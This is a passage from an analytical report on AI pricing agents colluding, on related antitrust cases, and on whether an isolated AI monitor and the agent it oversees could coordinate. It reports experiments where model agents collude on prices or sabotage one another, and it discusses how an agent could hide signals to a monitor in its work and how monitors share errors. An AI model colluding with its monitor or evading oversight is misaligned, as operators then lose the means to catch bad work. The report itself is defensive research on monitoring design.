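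Mixing models does not reliably prevent collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers colluded more successfully together than groups using only one of those models. Profits fell almost to the competitive level when the four sellers used four different models, but the evidence for this drop is weaker once Lee corrects for the number of mixtures tested.

Prices also depend heavily on what the agents can see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of sellers, with five runs for each set-up. Sellers that saw each other's prices and a detailed history charged about the monopoly price. Either hiding the competitor's price or replacing the history with a summary roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. When the researchers made both changes, and also had the agents update less often and choose a range of prices with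 a probability for each, only 13% of the excess remained.

Hiding prices was less effective when only one seller could not see its competitor's price. In one run, that seller worked out from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It raised its price after its competitor did and earned 71% of the profit late in the run, while prices stayed well above the competitive level. A single run can't show how often this would happen, but it shows that a seller can learn about a competitor's price without seeing it.

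Private messages would probably still help such agents. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Stanford Law School's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* describes simulated sellers that began to collude tacitly without being prompted, and colluded more strongly when they could communicate. Cutting off communication may therefore reduce collusion between language models without preventing it.

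### Telling the software not to collude

Telling pricing software not to collude can lead it to charge more. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this instruction on pairs of sellers based on a small DeepSeek model, in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. Sellers told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average. When they were also told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.90 and made less profit. GPT-5.4 responded better to this kind of instruction, which suggests that the small model had trouble applying it.

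External enforcement may reduce collusion more effectively than instructions. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that external enforcement reduced collusion in experiments where firms chose how much to produce, but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

Enforcement can also affect different models very differently. In *Oversight is Not Compliance* (ICML 2026), Anto and Vazquez had a simulated regulator oversee pairs of sellers. The regulator either only recorded prices, asked a seller once to revise its price, or vetoed the price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level whatever the regulator did.

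Anto and Vazquez attribute these differences to each agent's "theory of the rule", which they inferred from its notes. DeepSeek treated the regulator's price cap as a target to exceed, and GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit to stay just below. Claude wrote about the competitive price as if it had discovered that price in the market. The researchers compared three written records: the agent's private notes, its public justification for the price, and a form disclosing its strategy. The form was the clearest, but none of the three reliably revealed which theory an agent had formed. An auditor who read only what the agents wrote could therefore misjudge how they would behave under a new rule.

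### How far do these results carry over to real markets?

Most of these experiments leave out the uncertain demand, different costs, new competitors and regulators that real firms face. *Collusion Risks* sets out this objection and replies that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as stable groups of competitors and predictable seasons. The reply is fair, but it doesn't establish whether these features outweigh the ones the experiments omit. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when they added noise or made demand unequal, but they acknowledge that their market is simple and that they studied only one length of game.

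The more serious problem is that small changes in the instructions, the model or the information it receives can move prices from near the monopoly level to near the competitive one. In winner-takes-all markets, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, Bichler and colleagues found that buyers kept 15% of the possible gains from trade under one language-model set-up and 95% under another. Nobody can say from these experiments how much collusion to expect when real shops adopt such software, particularly as many of the tests used small or cheap models.

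Fish and colleagues report that some firms have nonetheless begun to use generative AI for pricing, including several airlines, such as Delta, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. A shopkeeper who wanted to stay within the law might ask the model whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this in 2024, it replied that it would not.

### Which data may the software use?

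American law generally lets firms watch and match each other's public prices, and it can be just as lenient when they use software to do this. The FTC sued Amazon over Project Nessie, an algorithm that allegedly induced competitors to raise their prices. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, a law review article, Sethi explains that the court let the claim proceed but treated the algorithm as the conduct of a single company, which the FTC can challenge only if it shows an anticompetitive purpose.

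Other cases involve software that serves several competitors. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the hotels in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026. Sethi reads the ruling to mean that competitors who subscribe to the same price-recommendation service are only acting in parallel, which is not an agreement. The guests did not base their appeal on a claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, so the ruling gives little guidance on software that does.

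RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, used non-public data from competing landlords. After rents in Nashville had gone up 14.5%, an executive said of the software's role, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly". The Justice Department sued, and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage from using competing landlords' non-public data to recommend rents, and would let it train its models on such data only when they are at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions.

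States and cities disagree about whether laws on pricing software should cover software that uses public data. San Francisco's 2024 ban on rent-setting software covers only software that uses competitors' non-public data. New York's 2025 law on rents also covers software that coordinates landlords using public data. California's Assembly Bill 325, passed the same year, likewise makes no exception for public data in its rules on pricing algorithms that competitors share. The bill also makes it easier to bring a case without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

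A ban on pooling non-public data is a channel-based ban, since landlords may not learn each other's rents through a software company but may still look them up online. Its effect depends on what public prices leave out. For example, a landlord can advertise a flat at $2,000 a month and privately offer the first month free. Competitors reading the advertisement will miss the discount, but software that pools signed leases can reveal it.

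The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of what this is worth. If firms take T periods to notice an undercut, the condition for holding the monopoly price becomes

δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

At an interest rate of 10% a year, up to 126 firms could meet this condition if they noticed cheating after a month, but only 11 could if they noticed it after a year. These numbers aren't realistic estimates, because a landlord who lowers the rent cannot house the whole city. But they suggest that a ban on pooling recent data could make collusion considerably harder in a market with many landlords and hidden discounts.

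The ban on using competitors' non-public data would do much less in markets where customers pay the advertised price, such as petrol stations and many online shops. The sellers in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, Lee, and Bichler and colleagues had no such data, so this kind of ban would not have changed the results.

It also leaves software companies free to advise many competitors using public data. Such an adviser can recommend the same price to everyone, much as Schelling's mediator suggested the same reward to both people, and this solves the problem that the repeated-game calculation leaves out. The New York and California laws suit this case better than a rule about non-public data, but they may also discourage software that helps firms respond to changes in demand. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* suggests that California may do best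 to wait and see while the technology is changing so fast.

Sethi argues that if tests can identify the features that make pricing software collusive, courts could ban those features without hiding prices from the public. Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces could instead limit the data available to sellers' software. A marketplace might be able to withhold competitors' prices from the pricing tools it provides, but it would still have to show them to shoppers, and a seller could collect them from the same pages.

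## What can an isolated AI monitor and the agent it watches still share?

An operator who isolates an AI monitor still has to show it the agent's work, because a monitor is useful only if its verdict depends on what the agent did. The work is therefore a channel from the agent to the monitor, which the operator can narrow but can't close. Suppose the agent may submit only one of two prepared answers, so the monitor learns only which one it picked. If the operator hid that too, the monitor would have to give the same verdict in both cases, and it could never stop the worse answer without also stopping the better one.

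In the legal cases, the public channel stayed open mainly for investors and voters, but with an AI monitor, the overseer itself needs it.

While a route stays open, isolation can't rule out that the agent and the monitor will coordinate, though they may not use it. The route runs in one direction, but that may be enough, just as a super PAC can run the ad described in a campaign's redbox without replying to the campaign.

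### What isolation leaves in place

An isolated monitor and the agent it watches may share more than the work under review. They may read the same project files or the same log of past reviews. The agent may find out what the monitor decided, if only by seeing that a blocked change never took effect. Both were probably trained on much of the same public text, and they may be copies of one model.

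The table shows what each of these things could contribute, in principle, to the three requirements of lasting coordination.

| What they share | Shared understanding | Seeing what the other does | Consequences | Can the operator remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's work | Yes | The monitor sees the agent | None obvious | No |
| The monitor's decisions | Slowly, as the agent learns what passes | The agent sees the monitor | The monitor can block the agent | Partly |
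| Files and records | Yes | Yes, if both can write to them | None obvious | Mostly |
| Public text they learned from | Yes | No | No | Not after training |
| Common origin | Yes | Partly, if each can predict the other | No | Partly, by using a different model |

The table's column for consequences is nearly empty. A monitor could punish an agent by blocking good work, but the agent has no obvious way to punish the monitor. A cartel-like arrangement, in which members punish each other for breaking the agreement, therefore looks hard to build. But if an agent and its monitor had the same goal, as a campaign and its super PAC do, they might need only a shared understanding, and everything in the table could help them reach one.

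Shared files are the easiest of these to deal with, since the operator can give the monitor its own storage. They are also a proven weakness. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes cases from 2026 in which agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated through shared records and public code repositories.

### Why agents that work together need a channel

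Separating a monitor from an agent does relatively little harm, because the monitor can do its job without discussing it with the agent. Separation is more harmful for agents that have to build on one another's work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had 1,000 agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In an earlier project with dozens of agents, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of one another's work and stopped working together effectively. A platform that showed which parts still needed a proof solved the problem.

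For the larger team, Anthropic replaced that platform with a shared database and a shared code store. The agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway that passed requests to the model, the database and the code store. One program checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

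The database was a public channel because Anthropic could read everything in it. But the team finished in 28.7 hours and produced about two billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), more than any human staff could have read in that time.

Some teams can do without such a rich channel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 software projects for security flaws and discussed their findings on a shared forum. For the same amount of computation, they found about as many flaws in the projects' core code as agents that each searched a separate part alone. An operator can isolate agents with little loss in performance when the task divides into independent pieces. A long proof doesn't divide that way, because agents build on each other's results.

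### Copies can agree without communicating

Common origin matters most because it can produce a shared understanding without any message. Schelling's respondents could meet at Grand Central Station because each expected the other to find it obvious. Two copies of a model may agree on what is obvious more than two people usually do. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

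A monitor and the agent it watches will probably resemble each other less than the 30 game-building agents did, because those 30 all had the same job. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because their circumstances will differ.

Agents that act alike can still harm each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined their rewards. In another experiment, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing at first that the others existed. They soon treated one another as enemies and sabotaged one another's work. With the newest model tested, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with two older models, most runs ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement.

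These experiments suggest that copies don't automatically take each other's side. Their instructions matter a great deal, and a monitor's instructions are to catch bad work. The operator worries that training may have given both copies an aim that their instructions don't mention. If it did, they would share that aim without having agreed on it.

Copies can also fail together when their only shared aim is to do their jobs. If an agent overlooks a security flaw in its own code because it misunderstands how a function works, a copy reviewing the code may misunderstand the function in the same way and approve it. Isolation doesn't prevent this because the shared error doesn't require communication. The operator suffers the same harm as if the two had conspired.

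An operator who notices a monitor passing too much bad work may not be able to tell whether the monitor and the agent are colluding or only look coordinated because they share training data. Idowu and colleagues consider this the fundamental difficulty in monitoring AI systems for collusion.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Anderson recommends the obvious remedy, a monitor from another developer. How much this helps depends on how different the two models are.

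*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

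Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when their developers and designs differed. On the second leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 for sharing a developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. An operator who chooses a monitor capable enough to follow a strong agent may therefore get one that shares more of the agent's mistakes.

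Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Exam writers include tempting wrong options on purpose, and people choose them too.

Comparisons with people are more telling. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether one followed from the other. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

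n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Across three sets of questions, the corresponding figure for human judges was between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. But Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, which may make people's errors look more independent than they are.

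The difference is even larger in forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Choosing a monitor from a different developer seems to reduce the overlap, but the amount varies a lot. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a much smaller gap among 15 current models. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Chen also gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17, so an operator who used all 67 as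 monitors and took a vote would still have got those problems wrong.

Even a clear fall in correlation may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study false agreement, in which two models both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement is

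p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is what the correlation adds. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts 10% of false claims would reduce it to 6.3%.

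Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect whether the model treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second version of the method, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the two models.

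Some pairs of models differ a lot in the errors they make. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model on 62 tasks, while the average correlation between models in a weaker group was 0.90.

Most of these studies had models answer the same questions separately. A monitor instead reads what another model has written, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may then be more correlated. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The bias was stronger for models from the judge's own developer. A monitor could overrate an agent in the same way without intending to help it.

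*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to real monitoring. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model, then asked models to find them. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote them caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come more from the outside model's ability than from its different origin. A cheap outside model was no better than a copy of the writer. The study is small, and because Song planted the errors, it doesn't test whether a copy overlooks the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

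The evidence supports choosing a monitor from another model family if it is equally capable, but not giving up much accuracy to get one. Nor does it support assuming that a monitor from a different company will make independent errors.

### How far does the comparison with people hold?

The strongest link between the legal cases and AI oversight is that an overseer can read a message without understanding it. An operator with a complete record of an agent's work may miss what some part of it means to a reader with the same training as the agent, much as an election official may miss the meaning of a redbox. If a second AI system reads the record instead, the operator has to ask whether that system is any more trustworthy than the monitor.

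One of Anthropic's experiments also closely resembles the legal cases. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public board of listings.

Those agents stood to gain from high prices, however, and Valassis, US West and the campaigns with redboxes also stood to gain from coordinating. A monitor gets no share of what an agent gains by getting bad work past it. It would have a reason to help only if its training had given it an aim that the bad work served. The finding that companies published more when secret collusion became riskier is therefore only weak evidence about monitors. Companies may look for another way to communicate because collusion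 is worth money to them, but a monitor without a private channel may have no reason to look for an alternative.

Many monitors also lack a lasting relationship with the agent, like the one that kept the two petrol stations from undercutting each other. If a monitor remembers nothing from one review to the next, promises and threats about later dealings can't influence it. Anthropic observes that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. Much of what economists know about punishment and retaliation among colluding firms then no longer applies, unless the operator restores the relationship by giving the monitor a long memory. A shared aim would still be a problem, because the monitor and agent could act on it without promises or threats.

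Operators can also examine their systems in ways that no court can examine a company. An operator can give the same piece of work to many copies of a monitor, change one detail at a time and compare the verdicts. Nobody could rerun October 2008 without AirTran's answer to see whether Delta would still have charged for bags. An operator can also retrain a monitor it doubts, or stop using it, without proving an agreement. The long dispute over whether the law should require communication between the firms therefore matters much less here.

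Leniency laws would be less useful against AI systems, though. They work against cartels because each member knows what it has done and fears that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues point out that an AI system may collude without representing its behavior as collusion, and so have nothing to report.

The clearest difference is that nobody in this set-up has a right to free speech. The FCC cancelled Mercury's fine because it hadn't given fair warning, but an operator owes an agent no such warning and may forbid it to write anything the task doesn't require. The limits on the operator are practical, because the agent has to be able to do the work and the monitor has to be able to judge it.

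The legal cases are least useful for understanding the effects of common origin. US West and McLeod were separate companies with different owners, staff and plans, and each had to work out what the other's bids meant. None of the cases involved two parties that started out as one, so they can't show how much two copies of a model could coordinate without sending any signal.

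## Which limits on messages still work when a public channel is open?

A monitor has to read an agent's work, so an operator can't close the channel between them but can limit what passes through it. Regulators have faced a similar problem in auctions, campaigns and rental markets, where a public channel had to stay open. The table lists six kinds of limit they have used and what an AI operator could do in each case. Most of the evidence on how well these limits work is about people and companies, so the AI versions are suggestions by analogy.

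| Limit | Where regulators have used it | What an AI operator could do | Does it depend on the private/public line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer possible messages | Bid menus in spectrum auctions | Let the monitor answer only "pass", "review" or "block" | No |
| Less visible identity and history | Anonymous bidding | Keep each system from knowing which other system it faces | No |
| Delay and aggregation | The RealPage settlement on rent data | Release verdicts late or as totals | For RealPage, yes; for the operator, no |
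| Rules on content and purpose | EU commitments on shipping prices | Forbid the agent to address the monitor | Only if the rule's wording makes it |
| Receiver rules | New York City's rule on campaign material | Restrict what the monitor may base a verdict on | Only if the rule's wording makes it |
| Different origins | California's law on shared pricing algorithms | Use separate developers or training runs | No |

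The last column matters because a rule that depends on the private/public line stops working once the parties move to a public channel.

### A monitor with three answers

Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 code changes and gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100, which the agent can see. There are 101 possible scores, so one score can carry up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. If the monitor may answer only "pass", "review" or "block", one answer can carry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Over all the changes, the most the monitor could convey is

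1,000 × log₂ 101 ≈ 6,700 bits with scores, and 1,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,600 bits with three answers.

The shorter scale removes about three-quarters of the capacity. What remains is roughly 200 characters of ordinary text, enough for a sentence or two.

A monitor reaches these maximums only if it gives each answer equally often. If it passed 95% of the changes, sent 4% for review and blocked 1%, its answers could carry at most about 0.32 bits each, or 320 bits in total. An operator who knows roughly how often an honest monitor blocks work would have reason to look closely at one that used the three answers much more evenly.

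The FCC's bid menus seem to have had a similar effect. Bajari and Yeo found that nearly half of all bids exceeded the minimum in the auction where companies typed in their own amounts, compared with no more than 1.5% in three later auctions with menus. Much else had changed by then, however.

But a few bits sent through a narrow channel can be enough to change a decision. Delta learned little more than "probably yes" from AirTran's answer about baggage fees, and it still changed its decision.

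The three-answer scale also doesn't limit what the agent's own work conveys to the monitor. A change of 200 lines might contain 8,000 characters, which a computer typically stores as 64,000 bits. The task determines most of them. But if the agent could freely choose even 1%, a single change could carry 640 bits, about as much as 400 of the monitor's answers. An agent that shared an aim with its monitor could send all the messages itself, as a campaign with a redbox does.

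The main drawback of a short scale is that an honest agent learns only that the monitor has blocked its work, not what to fix. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they take effect. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, so it can look for a safer way to do the job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the company made auto mode the standard setting on several subscription plans in August 2026. An operator could send the reasons to a staff member instead of to the agent, but the staff member would have to read them and decide what to pass on.

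A monitor limited to a short scale can still reason at length before it gives its one-word answer. Anthropic's monitor does this only for actions that a quick first check has flagged. The extra reasoning reduced false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52.

### Hiding who is on the other side

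Anonymous bidding made retaliation harder because a company couldn't be sure who had outbid it. An AI operator could likewise remove names, version numbers and records of past reviews from what the agent and the monitor see. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents labels that change over time, so that no two agents can form a stable partnership.

Suppose an operator has four monitors and one of them is a copy of the agent. The copy would pass a certain kind of flawed change 80% of the time, and each of the others would pass it 20% of the time. If the agent wanted such a change to pass and knew which monitor was on duty, it could wait for the copy. If the operator assigns monitors at random and doesn't reveal which one is reviewing, the chance of the change passing is

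(80% + 3 × 20%) / 4 = 35%.

Dropping the copy would work even better, lowering the chance to 20%. Hiding identities is therefore most useful when the operator doesn't know which of its monitors is the weak one.

Anonymity is less useful against systems that behave the same way towards everyone. Every Gemini seller in Lee's pricing experiment opened at the same price, whichever models it was competing with. Similarly, an agent that treated every monitor as a possible ally wouldn't need to know which ones were allies. An agent's style may also reveal which model wrote the work, even without a name.

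Anonymity also makes honest monitors less effective, because a monitor that knows which agent it is watching can look for the mistakes that agent usually makes. The operator still needs to know who did what, so it should keep its own register of identities and hide it only from the two systems.

### Late or pooled verdicts

A sealed-bid auction hides every bid until all the companies have committed. Idowu and colleagues explain that antitrust specialists often recommend this format because a cartel member can undercut the others before the others find out. Cartel members therefore have to trust each other more than they would in an open auction.

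The RealPage settlement imposes a much longer delay. A federal judge approved it in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). RealPage can train its models on landlords' non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old and the lease has ended. Because about 7% of leases run for more than a year, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement presumes that a lease has ended only once the data are 16 months old. RealPage must also pool data over large areas. Its existing models may not identify effects in any area smaller than a state, and new models may not do so for any area smaller than the whole country.

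American antitrust agencies used to accept a much shorter delay. According to Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information*, a law firm's analysis, they considered data more than three months old unlikely to cause concern. Their policy, which they withdrew in 2023, also required companies to aggregate the data and have a third party anonymise them. A single waiting period for every industry was convenient, but data go out of date faster in some industries than in others, and a tenant who signed a year's lease three months ago is still paying the same rent.

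This is a problem for an operator who wants to delay a monitor's verdicts. Rent data eventually goes out of date, but an old verdict still shows what the monitor lets through as long as the monitor and its criteria stay the same. Delay slows down an agent that learns by trial and error, but it doesn't reduce how much the agent can eventually learn unless the operator changes the monitor in the meantime.

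Pooling reduces the total a great deal. Suppose the operator reveals only how many of the 1,000 changes the monitor passed, sent for review and blocked. The number of different reports the agent could receive is

(1,002 × 1,001) / 2 = 501,501,

so the report carries at most log₂ 501,501 ≈ 19 bits, compared with 1,600 for the individual answers.

The agent then doesn't know which of its changes failed. That is acceptable if it hands over a finished batch and never returns to it, but an agent that builds on its earlier changes will soon discover which ones are missing. A monitor that guards against immediate damage has to block a change at once, though the operator can delay explaining why.

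### Judging what a message is for

The shipping lines' commitments to the European Commission specified what a price announcement had to contain. The RealPage settlement also regulates content, by barring RealPage from discussing pricing strategies, or market trends based on non-public data, at its meetings with landlords who use its software. The Justice Department says that RealPage's antitrust compliance officer must attend these meetings and that the company must report anyone who brings up pricing strategies or market trends. The rule relies on someone at the meeting knowing enough about renting flats to recognise a forbidden remark.

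An AI operator could forbid the agent from addressing the monitor, or from writing anything the task doesn't require. This should work well against open appeals, such as a code comment asking the reviewer to approve the code, because a person or a simple program can spot most of them. It works badly when the enforcer doesn't understand what a message means to its recipient, as with the election official and "see on the go". The operator could have a more capable model enforce the rule, but if that model were capable enough and trustworthy, the operator could have used it as the monitor.

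Purpose is harder to judge than content. Suppose an agent deletes some files and adds the comment "safe to remove, backups exist". An honest reviewer needs that information, but the comment could also persuade a careless reviewer not to check. The operator faces the same difficulty as a court deciding whether a Delta executive was informing shareholders or encouraging other airlines. A ban on all such comments would be easier to enforce, but later maintainers would have no explanation for the deletion.

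### What the monitor may act on

A rule that restricts the receiver can be enforced without determining what the sender meant. New York City's rule, for example, depends on whether an outside group used material that a candidate had posted. The RealPage settlement also restricts the receiver by banning the use of competing landlords' non-public data. According to the Justice Department, this ban applies even if a landlord obtained the data elsewhere and typed them in.

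The settlement still depends on the line between private and public information, because the software may use anything available to the general public. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, called the settlement a sham. According to Common Dreams, Hepner said the first thing the group tells every lawmaker is "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The line is also hard to draw. In a July filing in the same case, the Justice Department (2026) specified that a paid subscription doesn't by itself make information non-public. A landlord could therefore pay for data that few tenants would ever see, and the data might still count as public.

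New York State's law on rent-setting software makes no such distinction. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) warns that software could break the law by using old prices that anyone can look up. This closes the gap Hepner complained about, but it may also cover harmless behaviour. One of the law's sponsors indicated it might apply to small landlords who use ChatGPT to analyse data, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025).

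The law may also restrict speech too much. A federal judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to win its free-speech challenge to the law and granted a preliminary injunction (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The injunction stops the state from enforcing part of the law while the case continues. New York's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*).

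The First Amendment doesn't stop an AI operator from telling a monitor to base its verdict only on what a change does and on a written list of criteria, whatever else the monitor has read. But as with New York City's rule, it is hard to prove what the monitor used. The operator can avoid much of this problem by withholding unnecessary material instead of telling the monitor to ignore it. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the record its monitor reads, so that the agent can't use them to win approval. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor performed worse when it saw those explanations together with the results of the agent's earlier actions.

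Withholding material from the monitor makes some harmless actions look suspicious, because the monitor lacks context. This limit also can't cover the action under review, which the monitor has to see.

### Separate developers

Two parties that rely on the same source may act alike without exchanging anything. The RealPage settlement addresses one version of this problem. RealPage's software needs about two years of a building's rental history, so for a new building it may have to borrow another building's. The Justice Department was concerned that competing landlords would charge similar rents if the software borrowed the same history for all of them, so the settlement bars RealPage from using the same substitute data for different owners in one metropolitan area. California's Assembly Bill 325 applies the idea more broadly. It prohibits agreements to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm",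 which the National Law Review describes as technology that two or more people use and that takes in competitors' data.

A monitor from a different developer has less in common with the agent before either sends a message. If a flaw in one company's training gave its model a hidden aim, another company's model would be less likely to have the same aim. A separate training run at the same company probably helps less, because the company is likely to reuse much of its data and methods.

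The evidence that diversity prevents collusion is mixed. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion between language models. But in Lee's experiment, two Gemini and two Claude sellers colluded more successfully than four sellers using either model alone. In both studies, the agents gained from cooperating, whereas a monitor normally doesn't. Different models also make many of the same errors, so using a model from another supplier doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

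An operator that uses a monitor from a different developer than its agents may have to accept a less capable one. It also has to show its code to a second company and test both systems whenever either developer releases an update. An easier precaution is to separate the people involved. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team training agents to perform well should not also decide how suspicious behaviour must be before the monitor raises an alarm. An operator can do this even if both models come from one developer.

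### Why isolate the monitor anyway?

If an operator adopted all six limits but still let the agent and the monitor exchange messages directly, those messages would undo much of the benefit. Restricting a monitor to three answers is pointless if it can also send the agent a paragraph, and hiding the monitor's identity achieves little if the agent can ask the monitor which model it is. Isolation is therefore worth keeping partly because the other limits depend on it.

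Banning private communication also makes coordination harder. As foreign leniency laws made secret cartels riskier, American companies published more information, but their prices and profit margins still fell, so the public channel evidently didn't replace everything they had lost. The effect isn't always large, though. Anthropic's simulated sellers matched one another's prices to the penny even after researchers removed their private channel.

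The strongest argument for isolation may be that it simplifies the record. If the agent and the monitor never talk, everything the monitor has learned from the agent is in the work it reviewed. An operator who doubts a verdict can give the same work to another monitor and compare the answers. If the two had talked first, the operator would have to find the conversation, work out which remarks had influenced the verdict, and repeat them to the second monitor. Aryal and colleagues could study what airline executives told one another on earnings calls, which leave transcripts, but could not have studied telephone calls the same way.

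A reasonable objection to removing private channels is that forbidden messages are often the best evidence of a conspiracy. A company that breaks a ban, for example, may leave emails or memos for investigators to find. An operator might learn more by leaving a direct line open between two AI systems and reading the messages, since systems that wanted to cooperate might say so plainly. This seems worth trying in a test, where bad work can do no damage. In real use, the operator would be giving the systems an extra way to coordinate and relying on its own ability to understand what they wrote.

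Isolation can also interfere with other safeguards. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication may keep an agent from reporting collusion, and that some designs scatter the evidence across several systems. The operator can reduce both problems by giving the agent and the monitor separate channels to the operator and keeping all records in one place. Instead of asking the agent a question, the monitor can return "review" and leave the question to a person. This takes staff time, so the operator has to decide how many such questions its staff can handle.

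The remaining danger is that an operator might take isolation as proof that the two systems can't coordinate, and stop checking a sample of the monitor's verdicts. The operator would then be less likely to notice bad work getting through, whether because of a message in the agent's work or a mistake that both systems made.

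## Can coordination be detected or deterred without finding a message?

An operator who checks a sample of a monitor's verdicts may notice that bad work is getting through without knowing why. This check is an outcome test, which looks for the results of coordination instead of the message that produced it. Competition authorities use outcome tests to look for cartels whose meetings they can't observe, often in public tenders, where a government invites companies to bid for a contract and usually picks the lowest bid.

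Suppose four road builders compete honestly, each working from its own costs, and bid 100, 106, 115 and 127. If they formed a cartel, they might agree that one should win at 130 while the others bid 138, 139 and 140 to make the contest look real. None of these bids is suspicious by itself, but together they look odd because the losing bids are so close to each other and the winning bid is well below them. Economists call a statistic that detects such patterns a screen.

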